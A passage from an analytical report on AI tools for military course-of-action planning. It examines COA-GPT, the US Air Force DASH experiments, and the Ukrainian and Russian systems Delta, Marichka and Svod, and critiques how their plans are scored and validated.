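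The scoring may also be flawed. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, warns that planners rewarded only for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the mistakes of attrition warfare. COA-GPT's game gave as many points for destroying an enemy unit as it deducted for losing a friendly one, an exchange that an army short of troops would rarely accept.

The Swedish program uses military knowledge only in the simulation that evaluates its plans. The plans themselves are nearly random, so the program needs thousands of simulated battles. It can only propose plans built from its list of platoons and boxes, which excludes actions such as blowing up a bridge or faking a retreat. A language model starts from doctrine and can propose such actions in a handful of drafts, but the drafts still need checking.

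### What changed by 2026

Later systems pair the model with other software that guides or checks it. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) describes a planner for groups of uncrewed ground vehicles. A model that can interpret images plans from a view of the whole battlefield, guided by an expert system (a program of hand-written rules).

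*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026, Zhengzhou University, China) reports the most demanding test. In it, bombers and fighters attack a defended command centre, so the figures do not apply to ground units, but the method could. One software agent looks for routes, a second estimates the success, losses and time for each route, and a third writes the orders. A rule-based checker returns invalid plans with a list of errors. Against a basic opponent, these plans succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a single language model writing the plan in one step. Without the route-finding agent, success fell to 65%, so most of the benefit seems to depend on sound spatial reasoning.

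Huang and colleagues also built a harder opponent, a small language model trained to predict where the attacking aircraft will fly. Against it, the full system succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for plans from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

COA-GPT is still experimental. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as a testbed that soldiers used at Fort Irwin in July 2026, during the Army's largest experimental exercise. Leaders can now draw their intentions on a shared map instead of typing them. The laboratory says the system could cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, but gives no results from the exercise.

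### A Korean design for every planning stage

These planners cover only part of a staff's work. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design for all of it in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. The three work at South Korea's defence ministry, Inha University and the country's Agency for Defense Development.

| Planning stage | Proposed technique |
|---|---|
| Analyse the mission | A language model extracts the tasks and purpose from the higher headquarters' written order |
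| Study terrain and weather | Simple rules define the area; AI picks out roads, rivers and high ground on digital maps and adds weather data |
| Locate the enemy | Image recognition, language processing and neural networks for sequential data combine incoming reports; a generative model trained on enemy doctrine estimates where undetected units are |
| Predict enemy plans | The models used for friendly plans, trained on enemy doctrine |
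| Develop courses of action | AI combines routes, enemy positions and available units into several feasible plans |
| Analyse them | An AI war game, trained on doctrine, past battles and plans that officers judged best, plays each one against the most likely enemy plan |
| Select one | The system compares chances of success, expected losses and reliability, and explains its ranking |

Park and colleagues propose a system that has not been built. They report no experiments and leave validation to future work. They want the final decision to stay with a commander.

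Using a separate technique for each stage makes sense because an officer can then check the enemy map before it affects the plan. Some claims go too far, such as Park and colleagues' statement that current AI can generate all possible courses of action if it has the necessary data. The Swedish program examined only about 4,500 of 289 billion possible plans for ten platoons, even with the choice reduced to 14 boxes.

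The treatment of undetected enemies also needs more work. The proposed map uses solid lines for units that someone has seen and dashed lines for units the model has inferred from doctrine. A war game has to assign positions to the inferred units before it can calculate a result. Unless it tries several positions for them, the final ranking will be based on guessed positions as though they had been observed. An enemy can also exploit this by departing from its doctrine when it places its guns.

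### A score inherits the combat model's mistakes

In the loss table above, a prepared defender twice as strong as the attacker inflicts 65% losses in a round, but one three times as strong inflicts only 30%. There is no obvious military reason for this. A search is good at finding such flaws because it keeps whatever scores well, whether the score comes from a clever deployment or a mistake in the table. Here it could hold back a platoon that a sensible commander would send.

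The Swedish simulation also ignores terrain and weather, and both forces tested have only infantry and tank platoons, with no artillery or drones. Like Wermeling's Baltic model, it is deterministic, so repeating the search shows how reliably the algorithm finds a good plan but not how often that plan would win. Rerunning the search with the values in the loss table raised and lowered by 10% would show whether seven platoons are still enough.

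Replacing the table with a language model doesn't solve this. According to DVIDS's *More than a buzzword*, students at the US Army's staff college used one to work out the results of their plans in a war game. They completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two using dice. The speed lets students explore more plans, but it doesn't show whether the results are right. Huang and colleagues had a language model rank seven plans by reading them. One plan suffered severe losses in simulation and came sixth, but the model ranked it fourth. Human experts also ranked that plan sixth, and their ranking differed from the simulation's only in the order of the top two.

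### The opponent is an assumption

On Rådmansö, the attackers' routes come from a recorded 2003 demonstration that involved no combat. The routes never change, even if five platoons are waiting in box 12. The program has therefore found a good response to one particular attack, but a real enemy that spotted those platoons could choose another road. COA-GPT's opponents were also scripted. They moved to fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, and fired at whatever came within range.

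Huang and colleagues found that a plan's success rate can depend heavily on the opponent it is tested against. One plan succeeded 84% of the time against an opponent that could not predict flight paths and 53% against one that could. In the easier of their two scenarios, Gemini's plans always succeeded against an opponent run by the language model GLM-5, but succeeded 59% of the time against the basic opponent and 48% against the predictive one. Testing only against GLM-5 would have missed the plans' weaknesses. A more elaborate opponent does not always make the test harder, however. When the researchers trained the predictive model without extra emphasis on the bombers, one plan's success rate rose from 62% to 90%, possibly because decoys misled the opponent.

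Human opponents are a useful check because they notice things a programmer missed. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports a plan to have US service members fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. Reversing the roles would test a planner, with the program writing the defence and experienced officers trying to break it.

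### From the simulator to the field

Even plans that hold up against a clever opponent have been tested only in simulations where units obey instantly and the computer has the position of every unit. COA-GPT, for example, received the coordinates of every enemy unit. A real staff works from partial reports, some of them hours old, and its subordinates may misread an order.

The best field evidence so far comes from a brigade that chose not to use AI to generate its plans. The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division took language models trained on Army doctrine to a ten-day exercise at Fort Polk in April 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports that the staff used them to analyse the mission, write orders and process more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources. The brigade could issue a first warning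 order within half an hour, and its battalions had their defence orders 72 hours ahead. They used the time to rehearse and build all the planned obstacles plus some extra ones, and their defence held. No comparable brigade did the exercise without AI, so it can't show how much the software contributed.

The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, left courses of action to the human staff because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". A US Army War College experiment also found that language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine. War on the Rocks reports that students at the Marine Corps staff college likewise used a language model more for analysing the mission than for later planning steps. These judgements apply to the models available at the time, and newer ones may reason better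 about terrain. Bell did think AI could help to test courses of action before a battle, as the Swedish simulation does.

An exercise like the one at Fort Polk could also test a plan generator. Two similar battalions would defend the same ground against the same opposing force, one using its staff's plan and the other using the program's. The organisers would need to repeat this with many battalions, because a good battalion can succeed despite a poor plan.

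## The US Air Force's tests of machine plans against human plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It gave planning problems to military crews and to newly written software, and compared their speed and accuracy. In the third experiment, 97% of the best tool's plans passed inspection, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. The problems involved air strikes and other short missions, and the Air Force has released very little about how it scored the plans.

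### How the experiments worked

Most of the participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks during an operation. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each DASH covered one of three consecutive decisions.

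| Experiment (2025) | Software teams | Crews | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Four companies, one military team | US, Canadian | What could we do about this object? |
| DASH-2, July | Six companies, one military team | US | Which available weapon system suits this target best? |
| DASH-3, September | Six companies, one military team | US, Canadian, British | Which supporting forces, routes and timings does the mission need? |

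The battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, which gave the Air Force a baseline. The software teams watched, wrote their programs in two weeks or less, and kept adjusting them with the battle managers' advice. The crews then used the programs in similar scenarios. This order probably made the software look slightly better than it was, because the crews had had more practice at this kind of problem by the final runs. A control group that did the last scenario without software would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

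### DASH-1 and DASH-2

In DASH-1, crews and software had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable for a given object, which could be a target, a person to rescue or a unit to resupply. The official release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh when crews had the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on a par with people's. It therefore produced at most one and a half times as many valid solutions per problem, so most of the gain came from responding to more problems.

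DASH-2 dealt with the choice of weapon. The options included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, many of them unfamiliar to the crews. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that they automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when something needed investigating, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Software that lists such options can help even if it is no faster than a person.

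The software also planned much faster than people did. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports figures from Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software therefore finished its set about 120 times as fast and produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

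Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. One of the battle managers said the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16 minutes. The Air Force has not reconciled these numbers. They may come from different tools or problems, so the 400-fold figure is best read as the rate in one comparison.

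The accounts also differ on whether the plans would work. General Claude said that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud, where the weapon's sensor would work poorly. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

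Both accounts can be true, because people make mistakes too. If people and software were each right 70% of the time, they would be equally accurate, and three in ten machine plans would still fail. However, the 70% figure is for one company's tool, the higher figure is an estimate for a corrected version, and Henley gives no percentage for the people.

Software that is as accurate as people will still produce more invalid plans if it generates far more plans overall. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be wrong. Checking even the ten plans in General Claude's example would take 16 minutes, at about a minute and a half each, which is as long as people needed to write three.

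An officer can save time by starting at the top of the ranked list and stopping at the first plan that passes. If each plan has an independent 70% chance of being valid, this takes about 1.4 checks on average. But the infrared mistake would not be independent from plan to plan, because a tool that ignores cloud could put several infrared weapons at the top of the list. An officer who also forgets about the cloud would accept the first one.

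Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron hosting the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some of these errors arose because the Air Force had not supplied weather variables. A person would have considered the weather without being told to. Adding a weather feed is easy enough, but it is harder to list everything else that experienced officers consider unprompted.

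### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The third experiment came closest to planning a whole mission. The software started with a target and a matching weapon system, then had to add whatever else the mission needed, such as refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences. It also had to work out routes, timings and final locations for every participant. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, while others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

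Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard. Ohlund described the machine recommendations as up to 90% faster. That figure must come from a different comparison, because going from 19 minutes to under one would cut the time by about 95%.

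Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training and put them under pressure, giving them one hour for problems that spanned several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes a mix of junior and senior operators, so the 48% does not come only from beginners, but it also does not measure how well experts plan familiar missions.

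The crews and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The crews often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tools retained them all. That advantage would matter in a war, when staffs also have to absorb unfamiliar information quickly. But the company whose software achieved the 97% result had first cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The time of under a minute excludes this work, which somebody would have to repeat whenever the data arrived in a new format.

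The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Picking the best score after the test exaggerates that tool's quality, even if all the tools are equally good. Suppose seven tools each have a true validity of 80%, and judges score 30 plans from each. The highest score will average about 89% by chance alone. This effect is too small to explain the gap between 48% and 97%. But the other tools may have been much worse than the best one, and the Air Force has not published their validity scores.

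The best tool's score is relevant because an air force would buy that tool. The fair way to measure it is to choose the winner on one set of problems and test it on another. Finney, however, said the series was meant to show that the process had improved, not that one vendor was better than another. For that purpose, the average across all the tools would be more informative than the best result.

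### What "viable and tactically valid" meant

The Air Force evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense, but has not named the judges or published their scoring rules. No technical report on the experiment seems to be public. The closest thing to scoring rules is the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to take part in DASH-3. Its criteria are speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. It also covers how many decisions the crew and software miss together, and how confident the operator is in the result.

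A viable plan was probably one that the available forces could carry out. Ohlund said the software accounted for fuel, time, routes and the grouping of forces, all of which can make a plan impossible. Tactical validity probably meant that the plan used those forces sensibly, for example by choosing a sensor that works in the expected weather. A single percentage for both doesn't show how much of the result depends on the judges' opinions, which are needed to assess tactics but not to calculate fuel.

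It would also help to know whether the judges, unlike CADET's, knew which plans came from a machine. Software output often looks more complete than notes a crew wrote under time pressure, and a judge might mark the notes down for lacking details that the crew had in mind but didn't write out.

The 97% figure describes the software's recommendations, not the decisions crews made after reading them. The request for proposals concerned the accuracy of the human-machine team, which is the more useful measure for a decision support system. A crew might catch the errors in the remaining 3%, or it might change a good plan into a bad one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on.

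### A feasible plan and a good one

Even a perfect validity score would not show that a tool chooses well. In the earlier three-sector example, all 28 ways to divide the six battalions are feasible if the roads are open. A program that picked one at random would score 100% for feasibility. Against the expected attack, it would hold sectors worth 4.9 points on average, while the best plan holds all 10. Judges of tactical validity would presumably reject obviously bad plans, such as sending all six battalions to the least important sector, but several mediocre plans would still pass.

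Scoring tools by the percentage of their plans that are valid can favor overly cautious planning. A tool that always sends twice as many aircraft as the mission needs will seldom propose an unworkable plan, but it will run out of aircraft sooner. When forces are scarce, the resources a plan uses matter almost as much as whether it succeeds.

Plans that are valid separately may also be impossible to carry out together. Suppose a bomber or a destroyer could hit the first target, but only the bomber could hit the second. A tool that handles one target at a time may recommend the bomber for both, though its crew can carry out only one of the recommendations. The right answer is to send the destroyer against the first target and the bomber against the second, even if the bomber would do slightly better against the first. Ohlund said after DASH-2 that the volume of options would let commanders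 attack several targets at once. That is true only if the options do not rely on the same aircraft, and the published results do not cover whether they did.

The Air Force knew that the quality of the plans was a separate question. In 2024 it planned a forerunner to DASH-3 on the same task, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) asked whether anyone could measure a plan's usefulness, cost and risk. The list of questions for DASH-3 does not include that question, and the Air Force has published no such measurements.

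The 48% validity rate for human plans is also less damning because a commander carries out only one plan. If a crew writes three options and each has an independent 48% chance of being valid, at least one will be valid 86% of the time, though the crew still has to recognise a valid one. A fairer contest would compare the plan each side would actually choose, and measure what it achieved and the resources it used or lost.

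### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions in an experiment called MASH, in which one company's tool passed its results to another's. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and, a week later, completed five or six with the software. The team also had that week to practise, and Henley gives no validity figure. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way, but that the first trends resembled the earlier results.

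Producing a plan was only one of the 13 battle management steps, and none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. Small error rates matter more when tools are linked. If software performed each of the 13 steps with 97% accuracy, and errors were independent and uncorrected, only about two thirds of the final plans would be free of error. People checking the work between steps would raise that share but use up some of the time saved.

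The U.S. Air Force (2026) scheduled another DASH for 13 to 23 July. Henley's release, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no speed or validity figures from this one, but it reports Ohlund's remark that the series is moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to game theory and problems with no perfect answer. Those problems are much closer to allocating scarce troops, but their answers are harder to mark as valid or invalid.

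### From air missions to a front line

Checking whether a plan is physically possible is the part of DASH most likely to carry over to ground troops. Moving a reserve of eight battalions requires roads, bridges that can bear the vehicles, fuel and a timetable that keeps the columns from blocking each other. If a strike destroys a bridge, software could work out new routes within a minute, much as the DASH-3 tools rerouted aircraft from a damaged base. A staff could check the new routes against known distances and weights if its road data were current.

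Faster planning matters less on the ground than in the air. In the 18 minutes saved, an aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers 240 kilometres, while a column of vehicles at 30 kilometres an hour covers nine. Ground staffs do have more planning time to save, and the brigade at Fort Polk used such time well. But after the order goes out, the battalions still need just as long to move and dig in.

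A brigade staff that has held the same sector for months knows which track floods and which battalion is exhausted, and much of this is not recorded in any spreadsheet. Such a staff would probably do better than 48%, while software working from incomplete reports would probably do worse than 97%. DASH tested neither condition, so it is unknown how much the gap would narrow.

Deployments also last much longer than the problems in DASH. A crew with an hour to plan an air mission can treat most of the situation as fixed. A battalion may stay in its position for weeks, which gives the enemy time to adapt, so a plan that deserved a top score on the first day may be bad by the tenth. To score a deployment, judges would have to play it out against an opponent who can change plans, then count the ground held and the troops left at the end.

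## Planning software in Ukraine and Russia: Marichka and Svod

Ukraine's commanders face the long deployments that DASH left out, and they are short of soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026) quotes a deputy commander of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion near Pokrovsk, whose unit is at about half strength and covers twice its former area. If both figures are relative to a full battalion, each square kilometre now has about a quarter as many soldiers as before. Some troops have spent up to a year at the front.

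The newest public figure for troop density seems to be Lee and Kofman's 2025 count of as few as six infantry per kilometre in the thinnest sectors. At that density, 7,200 infantry could man the forward positions along the whole 1,200-kilometre front, in a military of about a million. The real number is higher, and every position also needs replacements, drone crews and drivers. Still, the calculation helps explain why Taras Chmut, an analyst who heads a charity that supports the army, told the Associated Press that the main problem is how Ukraine manages and deploys its people, more than how many it has.

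The front is also hard to draw on a map. In May 2026, the Institute for the Study of War put the drone-saturated zone at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line. By November, Boserup (2026), in *Russia’s Army Bleeds Faster Than Ever and Still Walks Backwards*, put its depth at up to 30 kilometres. Inside this zone, neither army holds a continuous line, and Russian infiltrators set up strongpoints behind the Ukrainian ones, so the two sides' positions are mixed together. This makes it hard for planning software to calculate force ratios, which requires a list of the units in a sector, when the staff may not know which side controls that sector.

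### How units move between sectors

At the end of 2025 Ukraine prioritized defending Pokrovsk and Kupiansk. *Ukrainian forces under ‘intense’ pressure in south, as troop shortage bites* (Lister and Tarasova-Markina, 2026) gives this choice, along with confused command in the south, as a likely reason for the Russian advance into Huliaipole. The defenders there had held out for a long time without relief and suffered heavy losses. Drones can make up for missing infantry in open country, but in the town the attackers could shelter in buildings and basements. Ukraine's choice resembled the 3-2-0 deployment in the three-sector example, which gives up sector C.

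Reserves sent to a crisis tend to stay there. In August 2025 Russian infiltrators got as far as 20 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillia, and Ukraine sent in the 1st Azov Corps. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Russia set stage for climax of Battle of Donbas* (2026), the corps was still there more than a year later.

In August 2026 Ukraine's new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, reallocated headquarters as well as troops. Two task forces, built from the staffs of two of the army's best corps, took over the defence of the Donbas. Task Force Azov extended its front west into ground that another corps had just left. Task Force Center took charge of the 11th and 19th Corps, which had struggled with a mixture of exhausted and inexperienced brigades. The reorganisation let the army use its scarce competent staff officers across more of the front without pulling a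 brigade out of the line. A program that counts only troops and weapons would have recorded little of this change.

Russia has to make similar choices. The Institute for the Study of War assesses that Russia probably moved elite airborne and naval infantry units south from the Pokrovsk and Dobropillia areas in the spring of 2026, partly in response to Ukrainian counterattacks. By autumn its heaviest effort was at Dobropillia again. On 25 November a Ukrainian analyst reported that infiltration at Kupiansk had tripled in intensity, according to UA.News' *The situation in the Kupiansk sector is deteriorating due to Russian infiltration* (2026).

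### The programs, and who describes them

Most public information about this planning software comes from the two armies or from organisations that work with them. These sources have reasons to exaggerate, such as impressing donors, reassuring their own side or worrying the enemy.

| Program | Job | Latest known stage | Who reported that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Shared live map, intelligence, planning and mission control | In use throughout Ukraine's forces | Ukraine's defence ministry, a party to the war; outside analysts also describe its use |
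| Model 13 | Forecasts the next day's Russian drone activity | Some front-line units have begun using it | The joint NATO-Ukraine centre that supported its development |
| Model 32 | Drafts and ranks artillery plans | Prototype in testing | Ukraine's defence ministry |
| Marichka | Calculates the balance of forces, resources and losses, and models options | Pilot on training data | The Ukrainian military institute that developed it |
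| Svod | Combines intelligence and helps officers choose a course of action | Deployment planned from April 2026 | Russia's defence ministry, also a party, and analysts linked to Russian media |

The Institute for the Study of War is an American think tank that openly argues for more Western support for Ukraine.

### Delta supplies the picture

Delta began in 2014 and 2015 as a digital map made by members of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian reconnaissance group. Soldiers could mark Russian positions on it, but hardly anyone checked the entries. According to TechRadar's *Better than Palantir*, errors accumulated until commanders struggled to tell which reported vehicles were real. The developers later added feeds from about 350 surveillance cameras and satellite intelligence. The system had around 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022 and now has more than 200,000. The defence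 ministry made it mandatory for all units in August 2025.

24 Kanal's *Україна залучить ШІ до прогнозування ударів російських дронів* reports that Delta's Vezha module uses AI to find and mark Russian vehicles in satellite images and drone video. Most of this belongs to the first two steps of the chain from data to decision. The Institute for the Study of War credits Delta and the army's new corps headquarters with helping commanders plan better. It does not compare units with and without the system, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

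Newer modules record data that an allocation program would need. With Order Desk, which is still a pilot, soldiers order supplies and track the delivery to their position. UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje* reports first results of more than 10,000 orders in six weeks, totalling almost 500 tonnes, or about 50 kilograms an order. Each order keeps its full history, so a staff could see which routes work and how long deliveries take. These records would help in estimating whether a reserve will arrive in time, but they would not be enough, because a battalion is much easier to spot than a robot carrying 50 kilograms of water and batteries.

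In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country to use Delta. Germany will not have access to Ukrainian combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). The Bundeswehr would therefore get the software without the data that makes it most useful to Ukraine.

### What Marichka adds

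Ukraine's Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces presented Marichka on 22 July 2026. It is for headquarters at brigade level and above. Preparing a decision there takes 6 to 12 hours, according to the institute's head, Colonel Yurii Kliat. In that time, staffs work through about 20 documents, weighing the force ratio, the distribution of units and what those units can still do.

RBC-Ukraine's *Українську ШІ-систему "Марічка" презентували для командирів ЗСУ* (2026) reports that the institute wants Marichka to collect and verify data, calculate the balance of forces, estimate the resources and losses an action would involve, model the situation on an interactive map and alert the headquarters when something changes. Kliat expects this to take minutes and stresses that the commander will still decide.

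None of this has happened in a real headquarters, as far as anyone has reported. hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026) describes a pilot that the developers built on open-source information and were testing on training data, without any classified documents. The institute says Marichka completed its tasks on the test data, but not how many tasks it had, how hard they were or how often it made mistakes. The developers still had to secure its communications, then load documents marked for official use or secret, and later add more highly classified material. There seems to be no public report since July that Marichka has completed any of these stages.

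Marichka may also save less time than promised. TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* describes the 6 to 12 hours as what military standards allow, so a practised staff may already be faster. Suppose a brigade takes eight hours: three to collect and check reports, two to calculate, and three to argue about the options and write orders. If software cuts the calculation to a minute, the brigade still needs six hours. To cut the total to minutes, Marichka would also have to do most of the collecting and checking, and a trial on prepared data can't show that it does. In DASH-3, too, the company with the best tool had cleaned the data before timing began.

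Kliat argues that six hours can be fatal when the situation changes so quickly. That is plausible for some decisions. When infiltrators appear behind a position, sending a drone team within minutes may stop them from digging in. The argument is less convincing for moving a brigade between sectors, because the move itself takes much longer than the staff work.

Kliat compares Marichka to ChatGPT, but the institute keeps the system's technical details secret. It matters whether a language model does the arithmetic itself or passes the numbers to an ordinary program, because only the second method reliably gives the same answer each time.

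### Adding up combat potential

Marichka is supposed to calculate the ratio of the two sides' combat potentials, a standard step in Soviet-derived staff work. A staff gives one type of weapon a coefficient of 1 and rates the others against it by firepower, protection and mobility, sometimes also using results from trials or past wars. It multiplies the number of each weapon by its coefficient, adds up the points and reduces the total for missing crews, worn equipment or low ammunition. It then divides one side's total by the other's to get the ratio.

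The institute has not published its coefficients, so the ones below are invented.

| Weapon | Coefficient | Defender's number | Defender's points | Attacker's number | Attacker's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Infantry vehicles with their squads | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Howitzers | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 60 | 48 |
| Total | | | 56 | | 168 |

On paper the attacker has an advantage of three to one. If the defender has half its people and the attacker three quarters, their totals fall to 28 and 126 points, and the ratio rises to 4.5 to 1. A defender's staff that followed the three-to-one rule would want another 14 points of troops in the sector.

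The method distinguishes worn-out brigades from fresh ones, every staff can apply it the same way, and an officer can check each line. Software would do the sums faster and with fewer mistakes.

However, the table doesn't include drones, which cause 70 to 80% of battlefield casualties according to Kirichenko (2025). Suppose the defender has 40 drone teams and the attacker has 30, all fully manned.

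| Coefficient for one drone team | Defender's total | Attacker's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 126 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 141 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 108 | 186 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 228 | 276 | 1.2 to 1 |

The sector needs reinforcement only in the first row, although the forces are identical in all four. A staff can't derive a fixed coefficient for a weapon from casualty shares, because those shares reflect how the armies fight, including how far back they keep their tanks. For example, if drones cause 75% of the losses, this method would give them three times as many points as everything else together. Each team would then be worth 2.1 points for the defender but 12.6 for the attacker.

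A drone team's value also changes faster than a tank's. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces abruptly lost access to Starlink in early 2026, which helped Ukraine's counterattacks. Rubikon, Russia's elite drone organisation, became less effective over roughly the same period because Ukraine hunted its operators and Rubikon's rapid growth probably lowered its training standards. A table of coefficients from the previous summer would not have reflected either change.

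Adding the points together also wrongly assumes that each weapon contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Tanks near the front were close to useless for much of 2025. The Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026) reports that tanks advanced again in Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi near Lyman in September 2026, after drones had cut Russian supplies and Ukrainian forces had struck Russian drone pilots. The value of twenty tanks might therefore rise from almost nothing to a great deal within days. The total will also count a drone team three times if the team can reach three brigades' sectors and each brigade includes it, even though it can fly only one mission at a time.

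Two battles from the past year suggest that force ratios leave out a lot. At Dobropillia, officers of the 1st Azov Corps put Russia's advantage in personnel at six to one. They have an interest in making their task look hard, and a headcount is not a combat-potential score. But even at three to one, the rule of thumb would have put the defence at its limit, and in November the Russians were still a long way from controlling the city. The attackers also had many times more people at Huliaipole, where the defence gave way. The two battles differed most clearly in the quality of the defenders and in their drone and artillery support.

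Better data could improve the scores. Mission Control, Delta's module for drone operations, collected results and costs from tens of thousands of missions in half a year, according to Kompyuternoye Obozreniye's *Міноборони впровадило аналітику бойових витрат у систему Mission Control* (2026). A staff could use this data to replace a guessed coefficient with a measured hit rate. The staff would have to adjust for each team's location, because a team with 50 hits a week in front of Dobropillia has plenty of targets and won't match that rate after moving to a quiet sector.

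### One system for every level of command

Ukraine's defence ministry wants much more than a calculator for brigade staffs. Danylo Tsvok, who heads its AI research centre, told Reuters in June 2026 that the goal was a single system to recommend decisions at every level, from individual front-line units to strategic command. Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) also reports that he predicted a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years.

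Allocation is a good reason to connect the levels. Suppose three neighbouring brigades each have a planning program, and each program calculates a ratio of 4.5 to 1. All three programs recommend asking the corps for its one reserve battalion. Each recommendation is correct for its own brigade, but at least two of the brigades will not get the battalion. Only someone who sees all three sectors can decide, and a connected system could show that person what each choice would leave exposed.

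Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said in May that command posts from battalions to corps and above were still assessing numbers, training, supplies and weapons by hand (Ukrinform, *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU*, 2026). The institute has not disclosed whether Marichka will connect to Delta. If it doesn't, officers may have to copy data between the two systems, which would use up much of the time saved.

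Ukraine's earlier attempt at a similar system failed. The army ordered Dzvin, a command system for headquarters, in 2016 and froze it in 2021 after disputes about cost, deadlines and ownership. Delta survived partly because it started with people who needed a map for their own reconnaissance. Marichka comes from a research institute, and its developers do not yet know whether tired brigade staffs want it.

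Tsvok also claims in *Ukraine Bets on AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI is already helping Ukraine hold territory. This is plausible because the army widely uses AI in drones and image recognition, but it isn't evidence that software recommending where to put brigades helps.

Narrower tools have got further. Model 32, which NATO and Ukraine developed together, plans artillery missions. According to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks* (2026), it takes the available guns, ammunition and firing positions, discards every option that logistics, ballistics or the engagement zone rule out, and ranks the rest. Staffs can check whether a shell would reach the target from a given position, but they have no comparable test for a recommendation to leave Huliaipole thinly defended.

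### Svod

Russia's counterpart, Svod, is for tactical commanders, the officers who run the fighting on the ground. *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”* (2026), published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, summarises a Forbes article that relies on information from Russia's defence ministry. According to this account, Svod combines satellite data, aerial reconnaissance, intelligence reports and open sources into one picture, then uses automated analysis and AI modelling to help officers assess the situation and choose a course of action. The article does not explain how Svod generates or ranks those courses of action.

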